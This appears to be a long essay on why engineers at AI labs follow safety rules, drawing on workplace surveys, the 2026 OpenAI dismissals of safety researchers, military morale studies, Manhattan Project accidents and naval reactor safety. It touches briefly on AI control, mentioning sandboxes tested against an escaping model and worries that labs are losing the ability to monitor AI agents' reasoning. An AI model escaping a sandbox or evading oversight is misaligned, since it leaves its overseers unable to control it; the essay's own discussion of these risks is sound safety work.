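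These results favour rules like limits on access to model weights, which apply to everybody, ideally including executives, and protect something that obviously needs protecting. Searching one team's messages because its members have criticised the company would meet neither condition.

Students in these games made one decision about a stranger and earned about €10, so a lab can't infer from the results how far m would fall among engineers who work under monitoring for years. But the 10-point minimum resembles safety compliance, and any points above it resemble safety participation. Control secured the minimum and reduced the points above it. These effects cancelled out in Mannheim, but a lab that depends heavily on participation might lose more than it gained from control.

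### Legitimacy against penalties

Tom Tyler and Steven Blader of New York University asked employees why they follow rules. In an account for NYU Stern, the university's business school, they contrast command and control, which relies on monitoring, rewards and punishments, with self-regulation. Self-regulation relies on employees' belief that the people who make the rules are entitled to do so, which Tyler and Blader call legitimacy, and on a match between the company's values and their own.

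They distinguished ordinary compliance from deference, which means following a rule even when nobody would know if you broke it. To measure deference, they asked people how often they follow policies when doing so is unnecessary "because no one will know whether you did or not." They also asked how much attention supervisors paid to rule-following and how much it would hurt to get caught. Their analysis included the interaction of these last two answers, which is close to pF in the model above.

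Blader and Tyler surveyed 540 employees of a division of a multinational bank and found that legitimacy and shared values predicted rule-following better than monitoring and penalties did. They then surveyed 4,430 employees across the United States and asked 831 supervisors to rate their staff, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*. In the employees' own answers, legitimacy and shared values were again better predictors of deference and rule-breaking. Monitoring and penalties were better predictors of ordinary compliance, contrary to Blader and Tyler's expectations.

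That exception fits the model well. Ordinary compliance includes occasions when a supervisor might be watching, so the expected penalty matters. Deference covers the occasions when p is close to zero, so it depends on m alone. In the national survey, the chance that a supervisor would notice a breach also had a wider influence than the size of the penalty, whose effects were small. A lab that does want to deter people would therefore probably gain more from checking more often than from threatening harsher penalties.

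Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, cites an estimate that incentives at work account for only about 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour. He accepts that command and control can work if a company spends enough on it, but argues that it is costly and makes employees feel distrusted.

Surveys like these cannot show that legitimacy causes people to follow rules. Obedient people may be more likely to see their bosses as legitimate, and supervisors may pay closer attention to employees who have already broken a rule. One of the statements that Tyler and Blader used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". Agreeing with it is close to saying that one follows rules, so it is not very surprising that people who agree with it also tend to report following rules.

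People may also exaggerate how well they behave, possibly in every answer they give. The supervisors' ratings help with this, but supervisors can hardly rate what employees do when no supervisor could find out. Self-report is therefore almost the only evidence the study could collect on deference, the behaviour that matters most to a lab.

The 10% figure also needs care, because a survey can detect the effect of monitoring only if some employees are monitored more than others. If a bank watches all its cashiers equally closely, monitoring explains none of the differences between them, even if it keeps most of them honest. The surveys fall well short of supporting the Institute for Public Relations' advice to managers to "reduce or eliminate surveillance", because none of them measured employees' conduct again after their supervision was removed.

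### Penalties for people who are hard to replace

At an AI lab, the chance of getting caught breaking a rule varies widely from one rule to another. Software can log every request for model weights, so an engineer who copies them has a good chance of getting caught. But hardly anyone can tell whether the same engineer left an unfavorable test result out of a safety case.

Armies have executed deserters, but an employer's strongest ordinary penalty is dismissal, which is unusually weak against leading AI researchers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them great leverage over their employers. A dismissed researcher may soon get an offer from a rival. OpenAI has also given up one financial threat. According to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési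 záradékát az OpenAI* (2024), in May 2024 the company dropped disputed clauses from its exit papers and promised never to take back shares that employees had already earned, even if they refused to sign.

On 1 October 2026, however, OpenAI said that it had fired three prominent researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had recently posted publicly about the risks of AI. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the company as saying that they had acted "outside established company procedures".

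The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter and separate posts. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that labs are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

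Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Wang said she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it afterwards. She then opened a confidential email by accident in a phone app and soon told the executive. If colleagues conclude that she lost her job partly because she reported her mistake, they have a reason not to report their own.

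In their joint letter, the three fired researchers said they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site, about new models that are harder to monitor.

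OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that the company forgives good-faith mistakes, has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and generally keeps individual employment matters private. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken, so outsiders can't tell whether the company punished a serious breach or used a minor one as a pretext.

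OpenAI has a reasonable argument for acting if the breach was serious. If famous researchers can ignore information rules without consequence, everybody else learns that the rules are for people who are easier to replace. Engineers who had put up with the inconvenience might then stop following them. In the model, failing to punish can lower m as well as F.

A penalty deters a particular act only if people know what the act was. OpenAI staff who deal with METR know little more than that the company fired METR's main technical contact over something to do with those dealings. Their safest response is to tell METR less, even if that means leaving out things OpenAI would want it to hear. The punishment may therefore reduce safety participation without making anyone more careful with confidential files.

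Tyler also argues that whether employees see rules as legitimate depends mainly on whether they think their employer's decision procedures are fair, which bears on how OpenAI handled the dismissals. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI gave him no specific accusation that he could answer. Protecting employees' privacy is a good reason not to publish the details of a case, but it doesn't justify withholding them from the employee concerned. OpenAI could also have told its remaining staff, without identifying who did what, which kinds of disclosure it had found unacceptable and which kinds of contact with outside evaluators it still wanted.

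## Orders, reasons and morale in armies

Eighteenth-century armies could punish people more harshly than almost any employer could, but Baron Friedrich von Steuben, the Prussian officer who trained George Washington's troops during the Revolutionary War, found that giving orders was not enough. He wrote to a friend that in Europe an officer tells a soldier to do something and the soldier does it, but in America he had to say, "This is the reason why you ought to do that." Historians usually identify the friend as Baron de Gaudy, an old comrade from the Prussian army. The letter's date is uncertain, and von Steuben may have written it years after the training it describes.

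Von Steuben's remark is one man's impression, and he admired his new country. In his *Letter from New Windsor*, dated 4 July 1779, he praised a land without kings, prelates or "a lazy nobility". Recruits from such a place may have expected reasons more than Prussian peasants did. But von Steuben is best known for drill. He made soldiers repeat the same movements with musket and bayonet until a whole line could perform them together. Later armies have had to decide which actions to drill this way and which to leave to the judgement of people who know the purpose.

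### Mission command and drill

In mission command, a commander tells a unit what it must achieve and why, and lets subordinates decide how. The approach developed in the Prussian army during the nineteenth century, when battlefields had grown so large that a general's detailed instructions were often out of date when they arrived. German officers came to call it *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

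Suppose a company commander orders a platoon to hold a bridge so that enemy vehicles cannot reach the town behind it. The platoon leader arrives to find the vehicles crossing at a ford a mile downstream. A leader who was told only to hold the bridge will stay there or lose time asking for new instructions. A leader who also knows the purpose can send half the platoon to the ford and report the change. The purpose also rules out chasing a retreating enemy in the other direction, since that would not protect the town.

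In Deci and Ryan's theory, a good reason makes a person more willing to follow a rule. Under mission command, a platoon leader may already be entirely willing, but needs the reason to know what to do when the instructions no longer fit. Commanders must also accept that subordinates will sometimes judge badly, so mission command depends on training and mutual trust.

Armies that use mission command still fix many actions by drill. Soldiers learn set steps for clearing a jammed rifle, checking that a weapon is unloaded, reacting in the first seconds of an ambush and calling for artillery fire. Commanders also set boundaries that neighbouring units may not shoot across without permission. These rules cover cases where there is no time to think, other people need to know exactly what a soldier will do, or a mistake cannot be undone. Drill may also help with fear. Time's *Why Men Fight and Fear*,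 which reported psychologists' advice during the Second World War, said that well-trained soldiers forget their fear in action because they respond "by habit" to definite orders.

The division suits an AI lab fairly well. Responding to a serious security alert should be a drill, in which staff stop the job first and discuss it afterwards. The confusion in OpenAI's September incident arose at this point. Access to model weights should also be a matter of drill, because nobody can retrieve a stolen copy. Searching a new sandbox for weak points is closer to holding the town, because nobody can list all the steps in advance. An engineer who understands what an escaping model might try will search better.

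Mission command does not allow engineers to make exceptions in secret. A platoon leader who departs from the plan tells the commander, who may know something the platoon doesn't and can reverse the decision. An engineer who decides that a review is unnecessary and quietly skips it gives the lab no chance to overrule the decision.

### Testing the "Why We Fight" films

Early in the Second World War, the US Army doubted that its draftees cared about the war. *Why They Fight* (Wong, Kolditz and colleagues, 2003) quotes the newspaper editor William Allen White, who wrote that drafted soldiers "haven't the slightest enthusiasm for this war or this cause". General George C. Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had noticed that prepared lectures bored the troops, so he asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra to make films explaining why the country was fighting. Capra produced seven 50-minute films,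 a series called *Why We Fight*.

The Army then tested the programme against control groups, which was rare for a morale programme. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, describe the largest test, which involved 4,200 men and used *The Battle of Britain*, a film about Britain's resistance to German air attack in 1940. The researchers matched whole companies on features such as age, region of birth and scores on Army tests, and showed the film to half the men. Most of the soldiers filled in questionnaires before and after the showing. The rest did so only afterwards, in case the first questionnaire had primed people to notice particular points.

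To get honest answers, the researchers presented the questionnaire as a general opinion survey, mixed in questions unrelated to the film, promised anonymity and kept officers out of the room. The men answered a week after the showing, so the test measured what had stayed with them.

| Answer | Men who had not seen the film | Men who had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that British planes survived on the ground because the British scattered them around the airfields | 21% | 78% |
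| Said that Germany bombed Britain in order to invade and conquer it | 43% | 58% |
| Said that British resistance was the real reason the invasion failed | 48% | 70% |
| Thought it important to demand unconditional surrender | 60% | 62% |
| Would rather join the fighting overseas than serve in the United States | 38% | 41% |

A difference of about six percentage points was statistically significant. The film therefore greatly increased the men's knowledge and clearly changed how they interpreted the events it covered, but it had no detectable effect on their willingness to fight. Resentment of the enemy rose by one to four points. The other films the team tested had much the same effects. In the summary the Social Science Research Council published in June 1949, the effect on motivation was "little or no".

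*The Battle of Britain* failed to make recruits more willing to fight, even though most of them believed it. About 65% thought the film gave a true picture of events, and another 33% thought it essentially true if sometimes one-sided. Hovland and colleagues suspected that newspapers and newsreels had already given the recruits the general case for the war, so the film could add only details. Willingness to fight also depends on family, social pressure and the fear of death, which a film can do little to change. Engineers at a company that constantly discusses the dangers of AI are in a similar position, because another talk on why safety matters will mostly repeat what they have already heard.

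The test measured only what recruits in a training camp said they wanted, and the researchers did not follow them into battle to see how they behaved. It may also have missed effects that came later. In one study that measured men again after a delay, they had forgotten many of the facts they had learned, but some changes of opinion had lasted and a few had grown.

The films also explained the war as a whole, while von Steuben explained particular orders. A soldier may be convinced that Hitler must lose and still see no point in cleaning a rifle for the third time that day. An engineer can likewise believe that advanced AI is dangerous and think that a particular review does nothing to reduce the danger. The film experiments are therefore evidence against inspirational talks about the mission, but they are much less informative about a notice explaining why temporary copies of model weights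 are a risk.

Another of the team's experiments is more useful to anyone drafting such a notice. It compared a message that gave only the arguments for its position with one that also gave arguments against it. The two-sided message worked better on men who had more schooling or scored higher on intelligence tests, whatever their initial opinion, and on men who had started out opposed. The one-sided message worked best on less educated men who already agreed. AI engineers are highly educated, and the ones a lab most needs to persuade are opposed to the rule, so an announcement of a 14-day wait should probably include the best case against waiting. But this experiment measured opinions, and the films had changed soldiers' opinions without making them any more willing to act.

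### What soldiers said kept them going

Hovland's team belonged to the Army's Research Branch, which surveyed about half a million people during the war, according to The American Soldier in World War II's *About the Project*. Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues published the main results in *The American Soldier* (1949). The branch asked combat veterans what had mattered most in making them want to keep going and do as well as they could. The most common answer was getting the war over so that they could go home, followed by loyalty to the other men in the group. Stouffer concluded that officers and enlisted men "attached little importance to idealistic motives", as quoted by Wong and colleagues.

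People can misjudge their own motives, and soldiers had a particular reason to understate their ideals. Stouffer found that patriotic talk was among the strongest taboos in combat units, so a man who did fight for democracy might have been embarrassed to write it down. The Research Branch had better evidence that morale mattered. It measured companies' attitudes before they fought in Normandy and later counted the men they lost to causes other than enemy weapons, many of them psychological. Within a regiment, the three companies with the worst attitudes lost over 50% more men this way than the three with better attitudes.

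Stouffer's findings helped establish the idea that soldiers fight for each other. When Wong and colleagues asked American troops in Iraq the same question in 2003, "fighting for my buddies" was the most frequent answer. One soldier said that if a comrade died because of him, "it would be worse than death to me". These troops also talked about freedom and democracy much more readily than their predecessors. But the researchers interviewed them after three weeks of successful fighting, when it was easy to believe in the cause.

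Many soldiers also said that their friends' protection freed them from worrying about their own safety. Such trust is valuable in battle but could cause trouble in an AI lab. If an engineer is sure the next reviewer will catch any mistake, and the reviewer is sure the engineer has already checked, a fault can get past both.

### Comrades, ideology and fear in the German army

The German army is a harder case, because it fought for a monstrous cause and kept fighting long after defeat was obvious. In 1948 the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz attributed this mainly to what they called the primary group, the small unit of men who lived and fought together. From interviews with German prisoners, they concluded that a soldier kept fighting as long as his group gave him affection, respect and a sense of power, and the army met his physical needs. They wrote that political conviction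 sustained the army "only to a very slight extent" (quoted in Fritz, *We are trying . . . to change the face of the world*), though they allowed that loyalty to Hitler was a secondary motive.

The historian Omer Bartov disagreed, most fully in *Hitler's Army* (1991). He studied the Eastern Front, where losses were so heavy that many of these small groups can't have lasted long. Bartov argued that if friendship had held the army together, the army should have fallen apart there. He gave more weight to years of Nazi indoctrination, which taught soldiers to see the enemy as subhuman, and to savage discipline, under which the army executed thousands of its own men. Commanders punished desertion brutally but often tolerated crimes against civilians.

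The two accounts rest on different evidence, which may explain some of the disagreement. Prisoners had good reason to tell their captors that they had fought for their friends rather than for Hitler. But heavy casualties don't show that friendship was unimportant, because men can form new attachments quickly in danger. An earlier study of prisoners, by Peter Weidenreich, found a mixture of comradeship, fear, good leadership and faith in Hitler, none of which is easy to rule out.

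For a lab, the more important lesson of the German case is that small groups can be loyal to almost any purpose. Wong and colleagues recall that close groups of American soldiers in Vietnam sometimes turned on their own officers, and they cite one book's count of nearly 800 such attacks, known as "fragging". The psychologist Robert MacCoun has argued that researchers confuse social cohesion, which is how much the members of a group like one another, with task cohesion, which is their shared commitment to getting a job done. In his reading of the research, only task cohesion goes with better performance, and strong friendship can get in the way. Wong and colleagues maintain that friendship matters too, mainly because so many soldiers told them so, but this testimony is better evidence of what soldiers feel than of how well their units perform.

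### Executions and other terror

The strongest test of fear as discipline comes from the British army in the First World War. It passed more than 3,000 death sentences for desertion and other offences but carried out only about 12% and commuted the rest. Chen's *The deterrent effect of the death penalty?* (2025) explains that soldiers didn't know most of the condemned were spared, so they believed the risk of execution was high. The army wanted executions to frighten people, and Chen's *Deter or Spur?* describes them as immediate, brutal and public, with fellow soldiers doing the killing.

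Chen treated the secret commutations as roughly random, so he could compare later absences in units that saw a condemned man die with absences in units that did not. He counted absences from handwritten trial records and military police lists of wanted men. Overall, executions did little to discourage later desertion. In the abstract of an earlier version, Chen (2016) reported "some limited evidence" that shooting deserters reduced absences, so there may have been a small effect. When the executed man was Irish, absences rose, particularly among Irish soldiers. Chen's explanation is that many Irish soldiers already doubted that the British command had a right to their obedience, and that an execution turned doubt into resentment.

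In the earlier model's terms, British soldiers already thought the expected penalty was enormous, so one more execution could hardly raise it. Among Irish soldiers, an execution apparently reduced the wish to comply. Chen's comparison therefore measures the effect of carrying out an execution in an army where everyone already feared one. It can't show how many men would have deserted if the army had abolished the death penalty. Its reliability also depends on how random the choice of whom to shoot was. If generals tended to confirm sentences in units where discipline was already collapsing, later desertions there would make executions look less effective than they were.

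Fear can also keep people in place without making them do the job. Wong and colleagues interviewed more than 30 Iraqi prisoners in 2003 and expected them to talk about comrades or the homeland. Almost all said they had stayed because they were afraid of the ruling Baath Party, whose agents jailed and beat men suspected of leaving. Several had scars from earlier attempts to desert. Once the Americans arrived, small groups gave up, and several men said they would have shot any officer who tried to make them fight. Prisoners of an invading army have an obvious motive for saying they never wanted to resist it, but their units did fall apart.

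No employer can threaten anything comparable, but Chen's Irish result may still apply to punishments at work. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had publicly warned about the risks of AI. Colleagues who share their worries may already doubt the company's leaders, and if so, they are the most likely to resent the dismissals. A lab depends on these people to notice what others miss.

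### Far from the front

Unlike soldiers in wartime, an engineer who dislikes a rule can resign. Armies have to manage their objectors, but a lab with strict rules may lose them to a competitor with looser ones. The lab's compliance figures would then improve though nobody had changed their mind, and the people who left would be training models elsewhere. A lab therefore has more reason than an army to explain its rules to people who object, and to ask those who leave whether the rules drove them away.

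In combat, loyalty to the group and doing the job usually require the same thing, because a soldier who neglects his duty may watch a friend die that afternoon. When an engineer skips a review, any harm will probably fall on strangers much later, while the engineer's friends sit nearby waiting for results. A close team could therefore push its members to cut corners, unless it sees the review as part of the work it is proud of.

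The better comparison is with soldiers at quiet bases that the fighting had moved past. They faced little danger, their work was often dull, and they could not see what difference it made. The War Department's *What the Soldier Thinks* (November 1944) described their morale for commanders. In one large command, fewer than half the enlisted men thought their work was worthwhile. At one base, soldiers who felt they were "in the dark" about too many things were two and a half times as likely to call their work not worthwhile as soldiers who felt they knew all they needed to.

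This is only a correlation, and discontented men may complain more about everything, including their officers. But some soldiers described a change in their own units. One wrote that the men had griped until a new commanding officer arrived and explained the war as a whole and how their own job fitted into it. This explanation came from someone they worked with and concerned their own task, unlike a film made in Hollywood for the entire Army. A lab could copy this by having team leaders explain a new rule in terms of the team's own models and tools, instead of relying on an essay by the chief executive.

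According to the War Department, soldiers did not object to hard work but resented tasks that officers seemed to have invented to fill the time. One man complained of digging a hole, then filling it in a few days later to dig it somewhere else. At two quiet bases, about 70% of the men thought they spent some or a lot of their duty time on things that didn't seem important. A lab that asks engineers to fill in forms nobody reads can expect the same reaction, and engineers who have seen one pointless rule may be slower to believe the reasons given for the next.

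The War Department warned that "official explanations can backfire" where soldiers lack faith in their commanders. Officers' skill did not guarantee that faith. In one area 61% of the men said few or none of their officers took a personal interest in them, yet only a minority of these men thought none of their officers knew the job. Engineers may likewise admire a research director's technical judgement but suspect a safety rule exists for the sake of the share price.

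Much of the soldiers' distrust came from officers' privileges, their most frequent complaint after the wish to go home. Most accepted that greater responsibility brought some extra comforts, but they were angry when officers exempted themselves from rules whose stated reason applied to everyone. On one tropical base, enlisted men had to stay out of town after 5.30 p.m. because of malaria, but their officers did not. "A mosquito doesn't stop and look to see if he has bars on," one soldier wrote, referring to an officer's badges of rank. The exemption made the medical reason look false, though malaria was a real danger. A lab's safety rules would lose credibility in the same way if its executives used a new model while engineers were still waiting for its safety review.

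## Safety rules in nuclear weapons and submarine work

AI engineers have more in common with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, than with infantrymen. The scientists were experts on an urgent mission, working under security and safety rules that others had imposed. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom the project recruited at 24, told two stories in which people worked far better once they learned what their work was for. Both stories make him look rather good, and he told them in an entertaining talk about thirty years after the events, so it matters how far other records support them.

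### Feynman's card operators

Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes young soldiers with technical training who ran IBM punched-card machines at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in New Mexico. They were simulating the implosion that would set off a plutonium bomb. Each time they ran a deck of cards through a cycle of about a dozen steps, the simulated explosion moved forward by an instant. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months.

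Feynman persuaded the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, to get security clearance for a lecture. He told the soldiers about the bomb and explained what their results showed, for example that higher pressure meant a larger release of energy. They began working nights without supervision and inventing better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. Feynman thought that "all that had to be done was to tell them what it was".

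Historians at the laboratory confirm the jump but give it several causes. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, counts less than one simulation a month before the lecture and 12 from April to July 1945. Much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once, on cards of different colours, so that fewer machines stood idle. Faster multiplying machines had also come into use in November 1944, and in January 1945 Feynman had replaced a supervisor who, by Feynman's account, was too fascinated by the machines to do his job.

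The lecture still fits the timing better than the machines or the new boss do. Archer thinks Feynman gave it in March, a month in which the group completed nothing. But the laboratory had also settled on a bomb design and a July test date at the end of February, so the soldiers' work became more urgent at about the same time. The histories also rely partly on Feynman's reminiscences, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it seems.

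A second computing group of about 25 people, mostly women, provides a rough comparison. They used desk calculators, and *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) notes that nobody gave them Feynman's lecture. They had kept pace with the IBM machines for two days in a race before tiring, and they served the whole laboratory throughout the war. People can evidently do long, careful work without knowing its purpose, although some of these women were married to project scientists and may have guessed it.

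After the lecture, the soldiers stood out for their inventiveness, which is closer to safety participation than to compliance. Lewis credits them with the coloured cards. Later, when the laboratory needed one result urgently, Feynman ordered them to run only that problem, then left for three days because his wife had died. When he returned, he found white, blue and yellow decks in use and began to protest, but the soldiers told him to get out. They had noticed that a mistake on one card spread only slowly to its neighbours, so they were recalculating about ten cards around each error in a small, fast deck while the main deck kept moving. They had kept to the purpose of his order, and if their scheme had failed, they would have lost time.

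### Boxes on both sides of a wall

Feynman's other story is about safety at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that was separating uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb. The Army had told the staff almost nothing about what it was for. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited to correct their measurements and saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes.

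The Army had worked out how much purified uranium a bomb required and concluded that the plant would never hold that much in one place. It had overlooked that water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium atoms much more readily. In solution, a small fraction of the bomb quantity can start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation. According to Feynman, the Army first responded to the workers' alarm by saying that Segrè's visit proved it should never have let any information in.

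Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to deliver them. He found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room, but more boxes stood on the other side of the wall. A rule limiting the number of boxes in each room would have allowed this, but someone who knew that neutrons pass through walls would have seen the problem.

An officer told Feynman to give the staff the rules but keep the physics secret. Feynman answered that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand" how the danger worked. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos would otherwise take no responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

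The Oak Ridge engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When Feynman returned some months later, they showed him blueprints that he could not read. He pointed at a symbol, hoping to find out whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a flaw. They had missed it even though by then they understood the danger and had designed against this kind of failure.

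Other accounts confirm the visit, though few are independent of Feynman. *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, a page on the local tourism site Explore Oak Ridge that draws on a biography and a newspaper article, mentions solution stored in drums of 300 to 3,000 gallons. There is better evidence that people generally did not understand the danger. Hugh Paxton, who later led critical experiments at Los Alamos, wrote that engineers had to design the wartime plants without guidance on accidental chain reactions, because the experiments had to wait for enriched uranium. His history appears in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a course book compiled by Schlesser.

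The staff received the explanation together with new spacing rules, instructions to add neutron-absorbing cadmium, and a redesigned plant. Because the colonel gave way and allowed the explanation, nobody found out how well the staff would have followed the rules without it. Oak Ridge still had an accident in June 1958, 14 years after staff there were told the physics. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000) describes how uranium solution leaked past a valve, collected in a drum and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation.

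### Two men who knew the danger

Nuclear material is critical when each splitting atom causes, on average, one more to split, so that the chain reaction keeps itself going. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos measured how close a piece of plutonium was to this point by surrounding it with material that reflects escaping neutrons back into it. They added the reflector by hand, a little at a time, while listening to a neutron counter.

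On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian came back alone to finish an experiment from earlier in the day. He was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere when the counter showed that the next brick would take the assembly past the critical point. As he pulled the brick away, he dropped it onto the pile, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Dragon Bites Twice*. He took the stack apart by hand to stop the reaction, which added to his radiation dose, and died 25 days later.

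Louis Slotin knew Daghlian, and both had worked on an earlier experiment that made uranium critical for a fraction of a second. On 21 May 1946 Slotin was showing colleagues how to bring two beryllium shells together around the same plutonium core. If the shells closed completely, the core would go past critical. A guard named Cleary said in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* that Slotin was using a screwdriver to lever the shells apart and remove the spacers between them. The screwdriver slipped, the spacers fell out and the shells crashed together. Cleary saw a blue light and felt intense heat. Slotin knocked the shells apart almost at once, which probably saved others in the room. He died on 30 May.

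Both men had been told about the dangers. According to Hawkins (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's health staff had only one duty in these experiments, to make sure the experimenters knew the dangers. Hawkins, who wrote the account in 1946, noted that the experiments seemed so safe when done properly that they bred "a feeling of overconfidence". Slotin had also seen what happened to Daghlian, and Enrico Fermi, one of the project's leading physicists, reportedly told him he would be dead within a year if he continued the experiments.

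The men had few binding rules. Safety staff advised, and the leaders of each group and division were responsible for the work under them. According to Hawkins, neither the Health Group nor the Safety Group was a police agency, and both relied on cooperation. The accidents are therefore evidence of how well knowledge protects experts who have few other restraints. Each uneventful experiment made the next one feel safer, just as skipping a review without consequences makes an engineer feel safer skipping another.

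After Daghlian's death the laboratory required at least two people to be present. Slotin complied, and seven other people were in the room when his screwdriver slipped. The radiation reached all of them. The rule prohibited working alone, as Daghlian had, but still allowed people to move the reflector by hand, which was the dangerous part.

Paxton blames wartime urgency for the manual method. That may explain why Daghlian used it, but Slotin died nine months after the war ended. The second volume of *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) reports that by then the director had ordered staff to stop any practice they knew to be unsafe, whatever its priority. The order did not stop the manual method, because Slotin, its most experienced user, evidently still thought he could control it.

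Truslow and Smith report that Slotin's death showed that such accidents could happen with "the most senior personnel in charge". The laboratory stopped hand experiments and had operators run the equipment by remote control from a distance. Accidents continued, and a Los Alamos assembly called Godiva went out of control in 1954 and again in 1957. The second accident wrecked it, but its operators were about a quarter of a mile away and were unharmed. Remote operation did not depend on anyone's skill or mood that day, and OpenAI's Control Room is a restraint of the same kind.

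Paxton himself warned against taking this too far. He thought that detailed rules written by remote authorities encouraged people on the spot to feel that "someone else is taking care of us", and that inflexible rules led to awkward procedures, which invited improvisation. He preferred to arrange equipment so that the correct way of working was also the convenient one. Access to model weights could be designed the same way. If requesting access takes ten seconds, engineers have less reason to keep a copy.

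Roy Reider, who worked on safety at Los Alamos, drew a harsher lesson in a talk that Schlesser also reprints. A series of explosions there had killed six employees, and the most common failing was the lack of an approved procedure. His staff protested that he had twice asked for procedures. Reider replied that he could have asked 40 times and still been at fault, because he had not used everything in his power to get them.

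### Rickover's reactor operators

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who founded the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982, demanded understanding and obedience from the same people. He interviewed officer candidates himself and rejected many. Those he accepted, along with the enlisted operators, spent about six months studying physics and engineering and then about six months running a real reactor on land. They had to qualify again on their own ship.

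Submarine reactor operators learned why the reactor behaved as it did, then ran it by following written procedures step by step. Operators who thought a step was wrong, or who could not carry it out as written, had to put the plant in a safe condition, report the problem and wait for someone with authority to approve a change. They also had a duty to question, so a junior sailor who saw an officer about to open the wrong valve was expected to speak up, loudly if necessary.

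Operators need technical training to carry out that duty, because someone who has only memorised the steps cannot tell when a reading makes no sense. The procedure, in turn, keeps them from acting on confidence alone. Slotin had the knowledge that Rickover's system tried to give every operator, but nothing required him to stop and get a colleague's agreement before picking up the screwdriver.

*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* describes the safety culture of the US naval reactor programme, which Bowman then directed. He gave the statement to Congress in 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia had raised the question of what NASA could learn from the programme. He credited its culture with 55 years of success and stressed that safety was part of everybody's job, not the work of a separate department. US naval reactors have never had an accident that released dangerous amounts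 of radiation, whereas the Soviet navy had several, including one on the submarine K-19 in 1961 that killed eight men within weeks. The two navies also differed in reactor design, budgets and the pace of shipbuilding, so training explains only part of the contrast, and nobody can say how much.

Fear may also explain some of it. Rickover was famously harsh, and his inspectors could end a career. Even so, in 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped required daily checks of the reactor's cooling water for weeks and then filled in the log as if they had done them. These sailors had been through the selection and training, and they knew what the checks were for.

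Following a procedure strictly can be dangerous if the procedure is wrong for the situation. The submarine USS Thresher probably lost her reactor's power in the minutes before she sank in 1963. The standard steps after a shutdown included closing valves that cut off steam to the engines. Raymond McCoole, the ship's reactor control officer, was ashore that day. He later said he would have delayed closing the valves so the ship could drive herself towards the surface. Rickover maintained that the steps were for normal conditions and never prevented a crew from saving the ship. His engineers nevertheless shortened the restart procedure afterwards.

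### What SUBSAFE certifies

The submarine Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive off New England, with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. In this account, a pipe joint failed and seawater sprayed over electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up. Bruce Rule, an acoustics expert who testified to the Navy's inquiry, later argued that an electrical fault came first and that the submarine did not flood until its hull collapsed.

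The shipyard had recently tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound, as many as it could without delaying the ship, and found 14% substandard. If the rest were similar, the submarine sailed with about 400 substandard joints. The yard knew enough to be worried, but no rule required it to stop.

Within two months the Navy set up the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It deliberately covers only what keeps the sea out of the submarine and what allows the crew to recover if water gets in. It does not cover weapons, reactors or whether the submarine can do its job.

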